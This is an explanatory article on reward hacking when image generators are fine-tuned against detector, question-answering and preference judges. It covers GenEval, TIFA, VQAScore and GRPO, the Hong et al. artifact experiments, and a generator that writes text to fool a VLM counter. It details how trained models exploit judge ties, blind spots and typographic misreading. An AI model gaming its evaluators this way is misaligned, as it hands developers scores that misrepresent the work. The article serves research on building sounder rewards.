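# Reward hacking of question-answering and detector rewards by image generators

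## What do these rewards measure, and how do they train an image generator?

A text-to-image generator turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers first train it on captioned images, and many then fine-tune it by reinforcement learning. The generator makes several pictures, another model scores them, and a training algorithm makes pictures like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scoring model, or set of models, is the judge, and its score is the reward. This use of reinforcement learning dates from 2023 and spread quickly from mid-2025. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, counted more than 200 papers since then on one family of algorithms alone, covering video, speech and 3D shapes as well as still images.

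Much of this training aims at compositional prompts, which specify several objects, counts, attributes or relations together, such as "three red apples left of a blue cup". If the generator draws two apples or a red cup, the judge has to detect the error. A detector reward comes from a judge that runs an object detector over the picture and computes a score from the objects, boxes and outlines it finds. A question-answering reward uses a vision-language model (VLM), which takes an image and text as input and produces text. The score is computed from the VLM's answers to questions about the picture, or from the probabilities of those answers. A preference reward, such as HPS or PickScore, comes from a model trained on human votes to predict which of two images people would pick. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao et al., 2026) sorts the field's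 rewards in much the same way.

The developer wants a good picture of three red apples to the left of a blue cup, and these scores are only proxies for that. Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting its errors while the picture still misses the developer's goal or moves further from it.

### What an object detector can check

The most widely used detector reward began as a benchmark. *GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) introduced it to compare generators automatically on simple scenes, using six prompt templates that range from "a photo of a bench" to two objects with two different colours. No template combines a count, two colours and a position, so the example of the apples and the cup combines several GenEval checks. These checks can be applied to it without much trouble.

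The pipeline starts with Mask2Former, an object detector. It was trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object, including apples and cups. For each object it finds, the detector returns a class name, a bounding box, a mask marking the object's pixels and a confidence between 0 and 1. GenEval keeps detections with confidence above 0.3. For counting prompts it raises this threshold to 0.9, because the detector reports too many doubtful boxes when several objects of one kind appear together. This change raised agreement with human counts from 0.37 to 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

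GenEval's counting task compares the number of objects the prompt asks for, such as three apples, with the number found in the image. Its other tasks set no upper limit on the number of objects, so a picture with three books and two laptops passes for the prompt "a photo of a book and a laptop".

GenEval identifies colour with a second model, CLIP, which measures how well an image and a caption match. It crops the picture to the apple's box, paints the pixels outside the mask grey, and uses CLIP to compare the result with captions such as "a photo of a red apple" and "a photo of a green apple", across ten colours. The best match becomes the apple's colour. Without the cropping and painting, CLIP can't tell which object's colour to name. On prompts with two coloured objects, these two steps raised kappa from 0.01 to 0.49.

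Position comes from the coordinates of the box centres. The cup counts as right of an apple, and the apple as left of the cup, if

$$x_{\text{cup}} > x_{\text{apple}} + 0.1\,(w_{\text{apple}} + w_{\text{cup}})$$

where $x$ is the horizontal centre of a box and $w$ its width. With an apple 80 pixels wide and a cup 100 pixels wide, the centres must lie more than 18 pixels apart. The margin is there because human annotators do not regard two merged or overlapping objects as side by side. With three apples, someone also has to decide whether every apple must pass or only one, a question that GenEval's own one-against-one position prompts never raise.

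The final score is 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise. Ghosh and colleagues tested GenEval against 6,000 human annotations of 1,200 images. It agreed with the annotators on 83% of judgements, while the annotators agreed with each other on 88%. GenEval agrees with people less often on images from newer generators. Ghosh and colleagues also found that the detector can draw one box around overlapping objects of the same kind, that a hole in an object can cause errors in the colour check, and that the detector makes mistakes on clip art because it was trained mostly on photographs.

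A pass-or-fail score is awkward for training. If only 3% of a generator's pictures for some prompt pass, about half of all batches of 24 will contain no pass at all, and then nothing distinguishes a near miss from a mess. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, therefore softened the GenEval checks when they turned them into a reward. For counting they used

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}}$$

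with $N_{\text{gen}}$ the number of objects found and $N_{\text{ref}}$ the number requested. Two apples earn 2/3, and so do four. For colour and position prompts, a correct object count earns part of the reward and the correct colour or position earns the rest.

Other detector rewards draw the lines elsewhere. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-R1*, used Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts any object name as a query and so escapes COCO's 80 classes. Their formula has a separate case for each type of prompt:

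$$R_{\text{Det}} = \begin{cases} 0.6\,R_{\text{spatial}} + 0.4 \cdot (\text{share of objects found}) & \text{if the prompt has a spatial relation} \\ \text{share of objects with the right count} & \text{if it has a number} \\ \text{share of objects found} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$R_{\text{spatial}}$ is 1 when the objects lie far enough apart in the right direction and 0 when the direction is wrong. In between, it equals the overlap of the two boxes. The apple prompt has both a spatial relation and a number, so if the cases are read from top to bottom, the spatial case applies and the number is never checked. One apple of any colour, far enough to the left of a cup, would score 1, even though the score ignores the number and colour in the prompt. Jiang and colleagues averaged this reward with a preference reward and a question-answering reward, among others, partly so that the generator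 could not exploit a single reward.

### What a question can check

Detectors identify objects and draw boxes around them. Their output gives little information about whether a dog is wet or a street looks like evening, but a VLM can at least attempt such questions.

*TIFA*, by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), is the origin of most of what followed. A language model breaks the prompt into elements and writes two questions for each. For the element "three" these would be "are there three apples?", with the choices yes and no, and "how many apples are there?", with the choices 1 to 4. A text-only question-answering model then tries to answer from the prompt, and TIFA throws out the questions on which it disagrees with the expected answer. What remains goes to a visual question-answering (VQA) model together with the picture. The score is the share of correct answers:

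$$S_{\text{TIFA}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[A_i^{\text{VQA}} = A_i\right]$$

Here $A_i$ is the expected answer to question $i$, $A_i^{\text{VQA}}$ is the model's answer, and the bracket is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Hu and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.60 between this score and human ratings of faithfulness. The correlation was 0.33 for CLIPScore, an older metric that uses CLIP to measure how similar the image is to the whole prompt.

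TIFA treats its questions as unrelated, and they aren't. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, collected cases where a VQA model denied that a picture contained a car and then confirmed that the car was playing soccer. Their remedy was to split the prompt into the smallest facts that can be true or false, ask one yes/no question about each, and record which questions depend on which. If the answer to a parent question is no, every question below it counts as no. With $a_i = 1$ for a yes and $a_i = 0$ for a no, the score is

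$$S_{\text{DSG}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \prod_{j \in \text{anc}(i)} a_j$$

where $\text{anc}(i)$ is the set of questions that question $i$ depends on, directly or through others. Suppose the generator draws three red apples and forgets the cup, and the VQA model makes the mistake from the soccer example:

| Question | Depends on | Model's answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there apples? | none | yes | yes |
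| 2. Are there three apples? | 1 | yes | yes |
| 3. Are the apples red? | 1 | yes | yes |
| 4. Is there a cup? | none | no | no |
| 5. Is the cup blue? | 4 | yes | no |
| 6. Are the apples left of the cup? | 1, 4 | yes | no |

This picture would score 5/6 with separate questions, but it scores 3/6 with dependent ones. On real data, with the VQA model PaLI, the dependency rule raised agreement with people on individual questions from 65.2% to 73.8% but barely changed the correlation with people's overall ratings (0.570 without the rule, 0.571 with it).

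Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, went the other way and dropped the decomposition. They objected that it breaks down on intricate prompts. From a sentence about one person talking happily on the phone while another sits angrily, the scene-graph method produced the question "is the someone happy?" Their VQAScore puts the whole prompt $t$ into a single question $q(t)$, "Does this figure show '…'? Please answer yes or no.", and reads off the probability that the VLM assigns to one word:

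$$S_{\text{VQAScore}} = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid \text{image},\, q(t))$$

Unlike a single yes or no, this number is graded, so it can rank two pictures that would both get a yes. On Winoground, a test whose paired captions use the same words in different arrangements, preference models such as PickScore did no better than chance, while VQAScore scored several times higher. However, a score of 0.4 for the apples and the cup doesn't show what went wrong.

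All of these began as evaluation tools, and their makers validated them for that use. Recognisable forms of them are still used as training rewards. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recipe from October 2026 in which a language model turns 10,000 prompts into tree-shaped checklists with 182,000 questions, about 18 per prompt, compared with an average of six in TIFA. The reward is the fraction of applicable questions that the judge, Qwen3.6-27B, answers with yes. The recipe also uses a preference reward trained on about five million human votes.

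### From scores to an update

Most current generators start from random noise and remove it step by step to form a picture. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats this process as a sequence of decisions. At each step, the generator is given the prompt and a half-finished picture and produces a slightly less noisy one. Only the finished picture receives a reward. The method needs just one number per picture, not access to the judge's internals, so any of the scores above can serve. One reward the paper tested used a text-similarity score to compare a VLM's description of the picture with the prompt. The paper noted that such a reward credits details only "to the extent that those visual details are legible to the VLM".

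The usual algorithm today is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which researchers borrowed from language model training. The generator makes a group of $G$ pictures for one prompt, and the algorithm compares them with each other. Liu and colleagues used groups of 24. Their generator was a flow-matching model, which normally follows a fixed path once the starting noise is set, so they added randomness at each step to vary the pictures and give every step a probability. They also cut the number of steps during training from 40 to 10. This made the pictures rougher, but GRPO only needs to rank them within the group.

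The advantage of picture $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A group of four pictures for the apples and the cup, scored with the six questions from the table, has a mean reward of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.26. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a judge that counts three apples in picture B when there are two.

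| Picture | Reward | Advantage | Reward, B miscounted | Advantage, B miscounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: as requested | 1.00 | +1.26 | 1.00 | +0.98 |
| B: two red apples left of a blue cup | 0.83 | +0.63 | 1.00 | +0.98 |
| C: three red apples, no cup | 0.50 | −0.63 | 0.50 | −0.70 |
| D: a blue cup, no apples | 0.33 | −1.26 | 0.33 | −1.26 |

Because of one wrong answer, the faulty picture now gets as strong a push as the correct one, and the correct one gets a weaker push than before. The problem is worse on hard prompts. If only one picture out of four scores 1 and the others score 0, its advantage is +1.73 and theirs is −0.58, even when the judge gave that 1 by mistake.

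Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the overall size of the differences between scores, so any group of scores gives a training signal unless they are all equal. Four VQAScores of 0.96, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.94 yield advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and so do scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A difference of 0.01 that comes only from the judge's bias toward certain backgrounds can therefore steer the generator as strongly as a missing cup.

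The update then raises the probability of every step that led to a picture with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. Written out, the algorithm computes the following quantity for every step $t$ of every picture $i$ and maximises its average:

$$\min\big(\rho_t^i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t^i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

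Here $\theta$ stands for the generator's parameters, and $\rho_t^i$ is the probability of step $t$ under the updated generator divided by its probability under the generator that made the picture. The clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a narrow band around 1 in a single update. $A_i$ is the same for every step of a picture, from the early steps that placed the cup to the late ones that put a shine on the apples. Training therefore also reinforces whatever else happened to be in a high-scoring picture.

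The last term is the KL penalty. It charges the generator for moving its output distribution $\pi_\theta$ away from that of the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price. Because each step in Flow-GRPO is a Gaussian with a known spread, the penalty takes a simple form:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\lVert \mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2 \Delta t}$$

This penalty is the squared distance between the average next steps of the new and original generators, scaled by the noise $\sigma_t$ and the step length $\Delta t$. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04 for the GenEval reward and to 0.01 for PickScore. The formula doesn't account for the prompt's meaning or the judge's mistakes, so it penalizes every departure from the original generator, including good ones.

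Ban and colleagues instead train with DiffusionNFT, which replaces the probability ratios with a weighted regression, but the weights still come from comparing pictures within a group.

### Where the score and the goal come apart

In reinforcement learning, the judge's score is called a proxy reward, and what the developer wants is called the true reward. The true reward for images has no formula, so human judgments are used to approximate it, but these are too slow and expensive to collect for every training image.

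Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the most careful definition of what can go wrong. A score deserves the name of proxy, they argue, only if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, which here would be the generator before fine-tuning. With $\tilde{R}$ for the proxy, $R$ for the true reward, and means and standard deviations taken over the base generator's pictures, the condition reads

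$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde{R} - \text{mean}(\tilde{R})}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}} \cdot \frac{R - \text{mean}(R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0$$

Reward hacking has occurred if optimising $\tilde{R}$ produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy had. The condition on $r$ excludes trivial cases, such as a score that was unrelated to the goal from the start. Requiring the true reward to fall is stricter than everyday usage. A generator that learns to fool the apple counter while its pictures stay as good as before would not qualify, though most people in the field would call it hacking, and this looser sense is more useful for images.

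When Ban and colleagues optimised a generator against a preference reward alone, either PickScore or the model trained on their own millions of votes, the reward kept rising while actual quality levelled off and then fell. Under the strict definition, this counts as reward hacking only once quality drops below that of the original generator.

A judge that agrees closely with people can still fail in this way, because agreement is an average over a set of test pictures, while training reinforces only the pictures that the judge rewards. Suppose the original generator makes 1,000 pictures for a hard prompt. Ten are correct, ten are wrong in a way the judge misses, and 980 are wrong in ways it catches. The judge and people agree on 990 of them, or 99%. Yet half of the 20 pictures that receive a reward are wrong, and the update reinforces all 20. If the faulty kind is easier to produce reliably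 than the correct kind, its share grows with every round, until the 99% describes a set of pictures that the generator no longer makes. The definition by Laidlaw and colleagues allows for this, because the proxy and the goal may differ by any amount on outcomes that are rare under the base policy.

The same reasoning explains why it should help to stay close to the original model, where the judge's agreement with people still holds. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that optimising the proxy minus a suitable penalty for leaving the base policy guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward, and that a better-correlated proxy needs a smaller penalty. Their theory supports basing the penalty on the chi-squared divergence between the situations that the two policies reach, rather than on the commonly used KL divergence. They tested it on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose regulation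 and a language model, so it supports a penalty for image generators only indirectly. The direct evidence comes from training runs such as those of Liu and colleagues, who reached the same GenEval score with and without a penalty but got visibly worse pictures without it.

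## What happens when one generator is trained on different rewards?

Liu and colleagues held the reward fixed and varied the penalty. Hong and colleagues trained one generator several times on the same prompts, changing only the reward. A fault that appears under only one reward probably comes from that reward, while a fault that appears under all of them needs another explanation.

### Four runs from one starting point

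The generator was Janus-Pro-1B, a small model that can both interpret and produce images. It generates a picture one discrete token at a time, as a language model generates text, and each token represents a small patch. Diffusion and flow models instead remove noise from the whole picture. Group-relative training carries over easily because each step whose probability it raises or lowers is now the choice of a token.

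Jiang and colleagues had assembled the 6,786 prompts used for training. The set contains no images, because this kind of training needs none: the judge scores whatever the generator produces. Some prompts come from the training set of T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of compositional prompts about colours, shapes, textures and relations. The rest come from a collection that Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had built to train a judge for *Can We Generate Images with CoT?* Each run made three passes through the prompts, or about 3,000 steps.

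One run used the preference reward HPS, one used a detector reward based on Grounding DINO, and one used both. The fourth used the outcome reward model (ORM), a judge built by Guo and colleagues. They asked GPT-4 for 200 countable everyday objects with colours and put these into GenEval's six templates, which gave 13,000 prompts. The generator Show-o drew about 50 pictures for each. Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned a VLM, LLaVA-OneVision, on 288,000 examples labelled yes or no for the question "Does this image accurately represent the prompt?" The reward is the probability that the model answers yes. They had designed the ORM to pick the best of 20 finished pictures, and using it this way raised Show-o's GenEval score from 53% to 63%. Thousands of training updates exploit a judge's errors far more than a choice among 20 pictures does.

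During training, Hong and colleagues tracked eight scores. Three came from the training judges. The other five came from held-out judges:

- PickScore, a preference model like HPS
- Aesthetic Score, a small network that predicts how attractive a picture is from its CLIP features
- DeQA, a language-model-based rating of image quality
- VQAScore, the probability of a yes to a question about the whole prompt
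- UnifiedReward, a VLM fine-tuned to rate quality and prompt match together

### Which scores rose and which fell

| Training reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, Aesthetic Score | detector score, ORM |
| Grounding DINO | detector score | HPS, Aesthetic Score, DeQA |
| ORM | ORM | HPS, Aesthetic Score, DeQA |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | both training rewards, more moderately | no clear pattern |

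PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward showed no consistent upward trend under any reward. With HPS as the reward, the scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200, where the published curves for that run end.

The flat scores are more informative than the falling ones. A detector doesn't measure beauty, so a drop in Aesthetic Score under a detector reward may only mean that training traded one quality for another. But PickScore and HPS are both meant to predict which picture people would choose, and only HPS rose reliably when HPS was the reward. Similarly, VQAScore and the ORM are based on two different VLMs' answers to almost the same question. If the ORM run had made pictures that matched their prompts much better, VQAScore should have risen too. It didn't rise consistently, which suggests that much of the ORM gain was specific to the ORM.

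A weakness of the curves is that each shows only one score on one category of prompts, such as spatial relations for the detector score and colour for the ORM. The categories also differ between the small generator and a larger one.

Hong and colleagues repeated the comparison on that larger generator, Janus-Pro-7B. In their supplement, they describe similar trends and add that the detector reward also raised the ORM score, which makes sense because both depend on recognisable objects. The detector reward still did not improve HPS, Aesthetic Score or DeQA.

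Jiang and colleagues had also trained Janus-Pro-7B on single rewards, with much less sign of a trade-off. Every single reward they tried raised the T2I-CompBench scores for colour, shape, texture, spatial relations and complex prompts. HPS raised the spatial score from 0.206 to 0.238, whereas Hong and colleagues saw detector scores fall. The detector reward raised the colour score from 0.636 to 0.742 even though it doesn't check colour. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to more of the requested objects appearing in the picture. Their set-up differed in several ways, including that the generator wrote a short plan in words before drawing and that training lasted 1,600 steps. So training on one reward does not always lower other scores. Whether it does may depend on how long training runs and how good the generator was to begin with.

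### What the pictures looked like

The run trained on HPS produced vivid backgrounds, dramatic lighting and striking colours, until the pictures looked oversaturated and unreal. The shapes and positions of objects also became less accurate. Adding the detector didn't fix this. The combined run still improved mostly on HPS, and its pictures stayed too colourful.

The detector and ORM rewards led to plainer pictures, with the requested objects in the middle and little around them. Hong and colleagues report lower diversity and a flatter, less realistic look as side effects. They attribute the plainness to how the rewards score pictures. A detector reward depends only on whether the named objects are present and where they are, so a detailed background does not raise the score. The ORM was trained on prompts that name one or two objects and little else, and it gives high scores to clear pictures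 of the main objects. A later section covers other causes of saturated, similar-looking pictures.

These descriptions rest on the researchers' own inspection of sample pictures. Jiang and colleagues provide better evidence from human ratings. They had eight graduate students rank pictures from four of their trained generators by visual appeal alone, with three points for first place and none for last. A generator trained only on a question-answering reward, with short questions such as "a red dog?", averaged 0.22 points, so it usually came last. A generator trained on HPS, the detector and the same questions together averaged 2.06. Their benchmark scores for colour were nearly equal, at 0.817 and 0.813 respectively. The students did not rate whether the pictures matched the prompts, so the ranking is not evidence that the colours were wrong, but it does show that a generator can reach the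 top benchmark scores with pictures that people find less appealing.

### Flaws that hardly affect the score

One kind of fault appeared under all four rewards. Hong and colleagues call these faults structural artifacts, meaning visible errors in the form of things, and describe three sorts:

- **Distorted geometry:** for the prompt "a photo of a cup above a tennis racket", the generators drew rackets that could not exist.
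- **Duplication and fragmentation:** people had extra limbs, and objects had broken or overlapping outlines.
- **Blending:** for "a photo of a person right of a bear", a human body ended in a bear's head.

Detectors miss most of these flaws because they locate whole objects. *SalArt-VQA* (2026), a test of whether VLMs understand such flaws, sorts them by what an annotator has to examine: the number of repeated parts, such as fingers or wheels, the relations between parts, the quality of a single part, the anatomy of a whole body, and the plausibility of the scene. A detector used to find a person returns a box around the person. A sixth finger on one hand doesn't change that output, and a third arm changes it only if it lowers the confidence or produces a second box. Some scoring rules even reward whole extra objects.

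To measure the problem, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair had the same prompt, and human annotators had labelled one clean and the other flawed. Each judge scored both pictures. A judge gets 1 for a pair if the clean picture scores higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the flawed one scores higher. Its accuracy is its average over all the pairs.

| Judge | Accuracy | Clean picture higher | Flawed picture higher | Tie |
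|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image-quality model) | 0.39 | 80 | 122 | 0 |
| Aesthetic Score | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |
| DeQA | 0.51 | 104 | 98 | 0 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 | 86 | 24 | 92 |
| ImageReward (preference model) | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| ArtifactReward (the repair described below) | 0.80 | 161 | 39 | 2 |

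HPS and the detector have similar accuracy for different reasons. HPS nearly always gives two pictures different scores, but the difference has little to do with whether a person has the right number of arms, so its accuracy is close to chance. The detector gave equal scores to 143 pairs (71%). In the other 59, it scored the clean picture higher 46 times (78%), presumably because the flaw was bad enough to disturb the detection. The ORM gave equal scores to 149 pairs and scored the clean picture higher in 39 of the other 53.

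A tie matters because of the way group-relative training uses scores. Take a group of eight pictures, the group size that Jiang and colleagues used, for the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster". Suppose three pictures are correct and clean, two have both objects in place but a handle that melts into the table, and three lack the toaster. If the detector gives the first five the same high score and the other three the same low score, the advantages are:

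| Pictures | Advantage of each |
|---|---|
| 3 correct and clean | +0.77 |
| 2 with a melted handle | +0.77 |
| 3 without a toaster | −1.29 |

The update reinforces the melted handles as strongly as the clean ones. If the generator improves until all eight pictures contain both objects, all eight scores are equal, and the reward no longer changes the generator, including how it draws handles.

A tie in reward doesn't favour the flawed picture over the clean one, so something else must favour artifacts if they become more common when the generator is trained on the detector. They might be easier to produce than clean objects, or they might accompany another change that the reward does favour. Hong and colleagues write that the generator exploits a loophole, but the pairs alone support only the weaker claim that these judges penalise such flaws little or not at all.

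The printed examples make HPS look worse than it is. They show the scores of a clean picture and a flawed one for each of four prompts, and HPS ranks the flawed picture higher in all four. Across all 202 pairs, it made this mistake in 94. For the handbag and the toaster, HPS gives the clean picture 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290, the ORM gives them 0.60 and 1.0, and the detector gives both 0.9. The pairs are a curated set, so the 71% tie rate among them is not an estimate of how often ties occur in training.

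### A reward for the absence of flaws

Hong and colleagues' fix, ArtifactReward, uses another VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, with a carefully worded question. It needs only about 200 labelled images because building it involves changing the question's wording, not the model's weights. The first version of the question was "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?"

The search for a better wording is called automatic prompt optimization, and it runs in rounds:

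1. The VLM answers the current question for the labelled images, and the procedure collects the images where the answer contradicts the label.
2. A language model receives samples of these errors, writes down what may be wrong with the question and proposes new versions.
3. Every version gets a score for how well the VLM's answers fit the labels, and the best few go into the next round.

With $y = 1$ for a flawed image and $y = 0$ for a clean one, the score for each image is the log-likelihood of its label:

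$$LL = y \log p_{\text{yes}} + (1-y)\log(1 - p_{\text{yes}})$$

An image flawed in the annotators' eyes thus counts heavily against a question if the VLM confidently answers no. An example of the resulting question directs the model to irregular lighting, object placement, blending errors and other anomalies, and tells it to ignore deliberate artistic style and intentional surrealism. Oddly, it mentions neither limbs nor duplicates. The reward is the probability of a no:

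$$R_{\text{Artifact}} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

This reward picked the clean picture in 161 of the 202 pairs (an accuracy of 0.80). In 39 pairs the flawed picture scored higher, so the reward would have pushed training the wrong way. Its main advantage over the detector is that it almost never ties. When the scores differ, the two are about equally reliable, with this reward correct 81% of the time and the detector 78%. Hong and colleagues don't report a separate test split, so the 0.80 may partly reflect images that were used to choose the question's wording. A question of a few sentences is too short to be fitted to 200 individual pictures, which limits the possible inflation, but accuracy on new images could well be lower.

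*ArtifactLens* (2026) also concludes that existing VLMs can detect artifacts if the set-up around them is good enough. It found that language models writing the judge's instructions tend to make the judge cautious, with phrases like "only mark artifacts when you're confident". This caution prevents false alarms but lets through subtle flaws, which a reward used in training needs to catch.

### Results on WISE

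Hong and colleagues then repeated every run with ArtifactReward added to the original reward. They also tried it with Jiang and colleagues' mix of rewards. Their main test was *WISE* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 prompts that require world knowledge. For example, "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o rates each picture from 0 to 2 for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. The table gives the averages on a scale from 0 to 1. The overall WiScore weights consistency at 70%, realism at 20% and aesthetic quality at 10%. Arrows point from the run without ArtifactReward to the run with it.

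| Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality | WiScore | Realism, 7B generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.296 → 0.300 | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.612 → 0.547 | 0.359 → 0.380 | 0.475 → 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 → 0.315 | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.440 → 0.507 | 0.329 → 0.382 | 0.517 → 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.321 → 0.334 | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.506 → 0.510 | 0.370 → 0.396 | 0.580 → 0.636 |
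| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.319 → 0.334 | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.596 → 0.521 | 0.379 → 0.401 | 0.570 → 0.647 |
| Mix from Jiang and colleagues | 0.337 → 0.344 | 0.495 → 0.558 | 0.568 → 0.520 | 0.392 → 0.404 | 0.593 → 0.645 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in every run. Aesthetic quality fell whenever the reward included HPS, which Hong and colleagues regard as a trade-off for less exaggerated colour. Consistency rose slightly on the small generator, but the gain under HPS was 8 points out of a possible 2,000 and could be noise.

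The numbers before the arrows fit less well with the idea that training ruined the pictures. On the 1B generator, every reward improved every WISE measure, including realism. By GPT-4o's ratings, none of these runs meets the strict definition of reward hacking, which requires the true reward to fall below its starting level. On the 7B generator, however, realism fell from 0.547 to 0.475 under HPS and to 0.517 under the detector, and WiScore fell from 0.469 to 0.451 under HPS. A likely explanation is that the small generator was so poor that almost any training on recognisable or attractive objects helped, while the larger one was already good enough for training to make it worse. This remains a guess, because the results cover only two sizes of one model family.

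Another benchmark, EvalAlign, helps show whether training causes the artifacts. It uses a fine-tuned VLM to rate how faithfully a picture matches reality. The untrained 1B generator scored 0.764, and the five runs without ArtifactReward scored between 0.756 and 0.784, so training on these rewards left the overall level of visible flaws about the same. With ArtifactReward, the scores were between 0.876 and 0.930. The 7B generator showed the same pattern, although its scores for the detector alone and for HPS plus the detector are identical to four decimals, which looks like a copying error. Artifacts are also common in much better generators. *MagicMirror* (2025), a large benchmark of such flaws, found significant ones even in pictures from GPT-image-1. Most plausibly, Janus-Pro already made distorted rackets and extra limbs, and training on HPS, the detector or the ORM raised the reward without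 removing them.

It is unclear how far the results extend to better generators. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) lists WISE scores of 0.62 for Qwen-Image and 0.80 for GPT-Image-1 under the older GPT-4o protocol, while the best Janus-Pro-1B run reached 0.40 and the best 7B run 0.54. Comparisons between papers are rough. Jiang and colleagues measured a rise from 0.35 to 0.54 from training the 7B generator with their method, while Hong and colleagues measured a rise from 0.47 to 0.52 for the same generator and method.

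Hong and colleagues found that training on a reward improves closely related scores, as when HPS raised Aesthetic Score. They raise this as an objection to HPS, but it also applies to the success of ArtifactReward. GPT-4o's realism rating is closely related to ArtifactReward, since its criteria include the absence of visible signs of AI generation. Part of the gain could therefore come from pictures that VLMs rate as clean but people wouldn't. The sample pictures do look better, but Hong and colleagues chose them, and all three benchmarks they used rely on models as judges. The third, LLM4LLM, rates visual quality and match with the prompt separately, and its gains were small. On the 7B generator, adding ArtifactReward to HPS plus the detector slightly lowered the visual rating, from 0.462 to 0.456.

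ArtifactReward is also a question-answering reward, so with longer training a generator could learn to exploit its errors too. The instruction to ignore deliberate style is one possible weakness, because if a generator drifted towards illustration, the reward might miss flaws that it would flag in a photograph. Hong and colleagues call the reward adaptive, and developers could label new failures and search for a new wording, but this would require people to keep checking the images.

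Another weakness is that the reward gives each picture only a single number. If a picture contains a perfect toaster and a melted handbag, every token gets the same advantage, including the tokens for the toaster. *Diagnose-to-Generate* (2026) addresses this with a judge called ARGUS that also predicts boxes around the flaws, so that training can assign the penalty to the handbag.

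## How can written words earn credit for a picture?

Distorted rackets and melted handles mostly leave a reward unchanged, but written words can raise it. In an early case from 2023, Black and colleagues fine-tuned the generator Stable Diffusion v1.4 on prompts of the form "n animals", with the VLM LLaVA as the judge. The generator wrote text that LLaVA read as the right number, instead of drawing that many animals. One image shows eight turtles below the words "sixx ttutttas".

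Black and colleagues describe the experiment in a short passage and one figure in an appendix. It shows that ordinary training can produce this exploit without anyone planning an attack. But they don't report how many pictures contained writing, when in training the writing appeared, or whether the counts got better or worse. They knew of no general way to prevent such exploits, so for their sample pictures they hand-picked the last version of the generator before it deteriorated.

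### Why a judge gives credit for writing

The VLM reward in that paper compares LLaVA's description of the picture with the prompt, using a measure called BERTScore. The recall version of this measure finds the closest match in the description for every word of the prompt:

$$R = \frac{1}{|p|}\sum_{i \in p}\ \max_{j \in d}\ \cos(\mathbf{p}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $d$ is the description, and $\mathbf{p}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$ are vectors representing the meanings of individual words in context. If the prompt is "six turtles" and LLaVA answers "eight turtles under the words 'six turtles'", the description is correct, but both words of the prompt still find a close match and the extra words don't lower the score. If the counting run used this reward, an image could earn it without LLaVA mistaking the writing for a count. Black and colleagues blame LLaVA's weakness to typographic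 attacks, in which written words make a vision model report what the words mean instead of what the picture depicts. Such a misreading would also earn the reward.

Direct questions leave a similar gap, because "How many turtles are there?" doesn't specify that the answer has to come from counting turtles. Reading is the right way to answer questions about a chart, a receipt or a street sign, and developers train VLMs to do it. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) point out in *QuISE* that this ability also lets misleading text redirect a model's answer. A judge that ignored all text would be harder to fool with a caption above the turtles, but it couldn't check the words on a shop sign that a prompt asked for.

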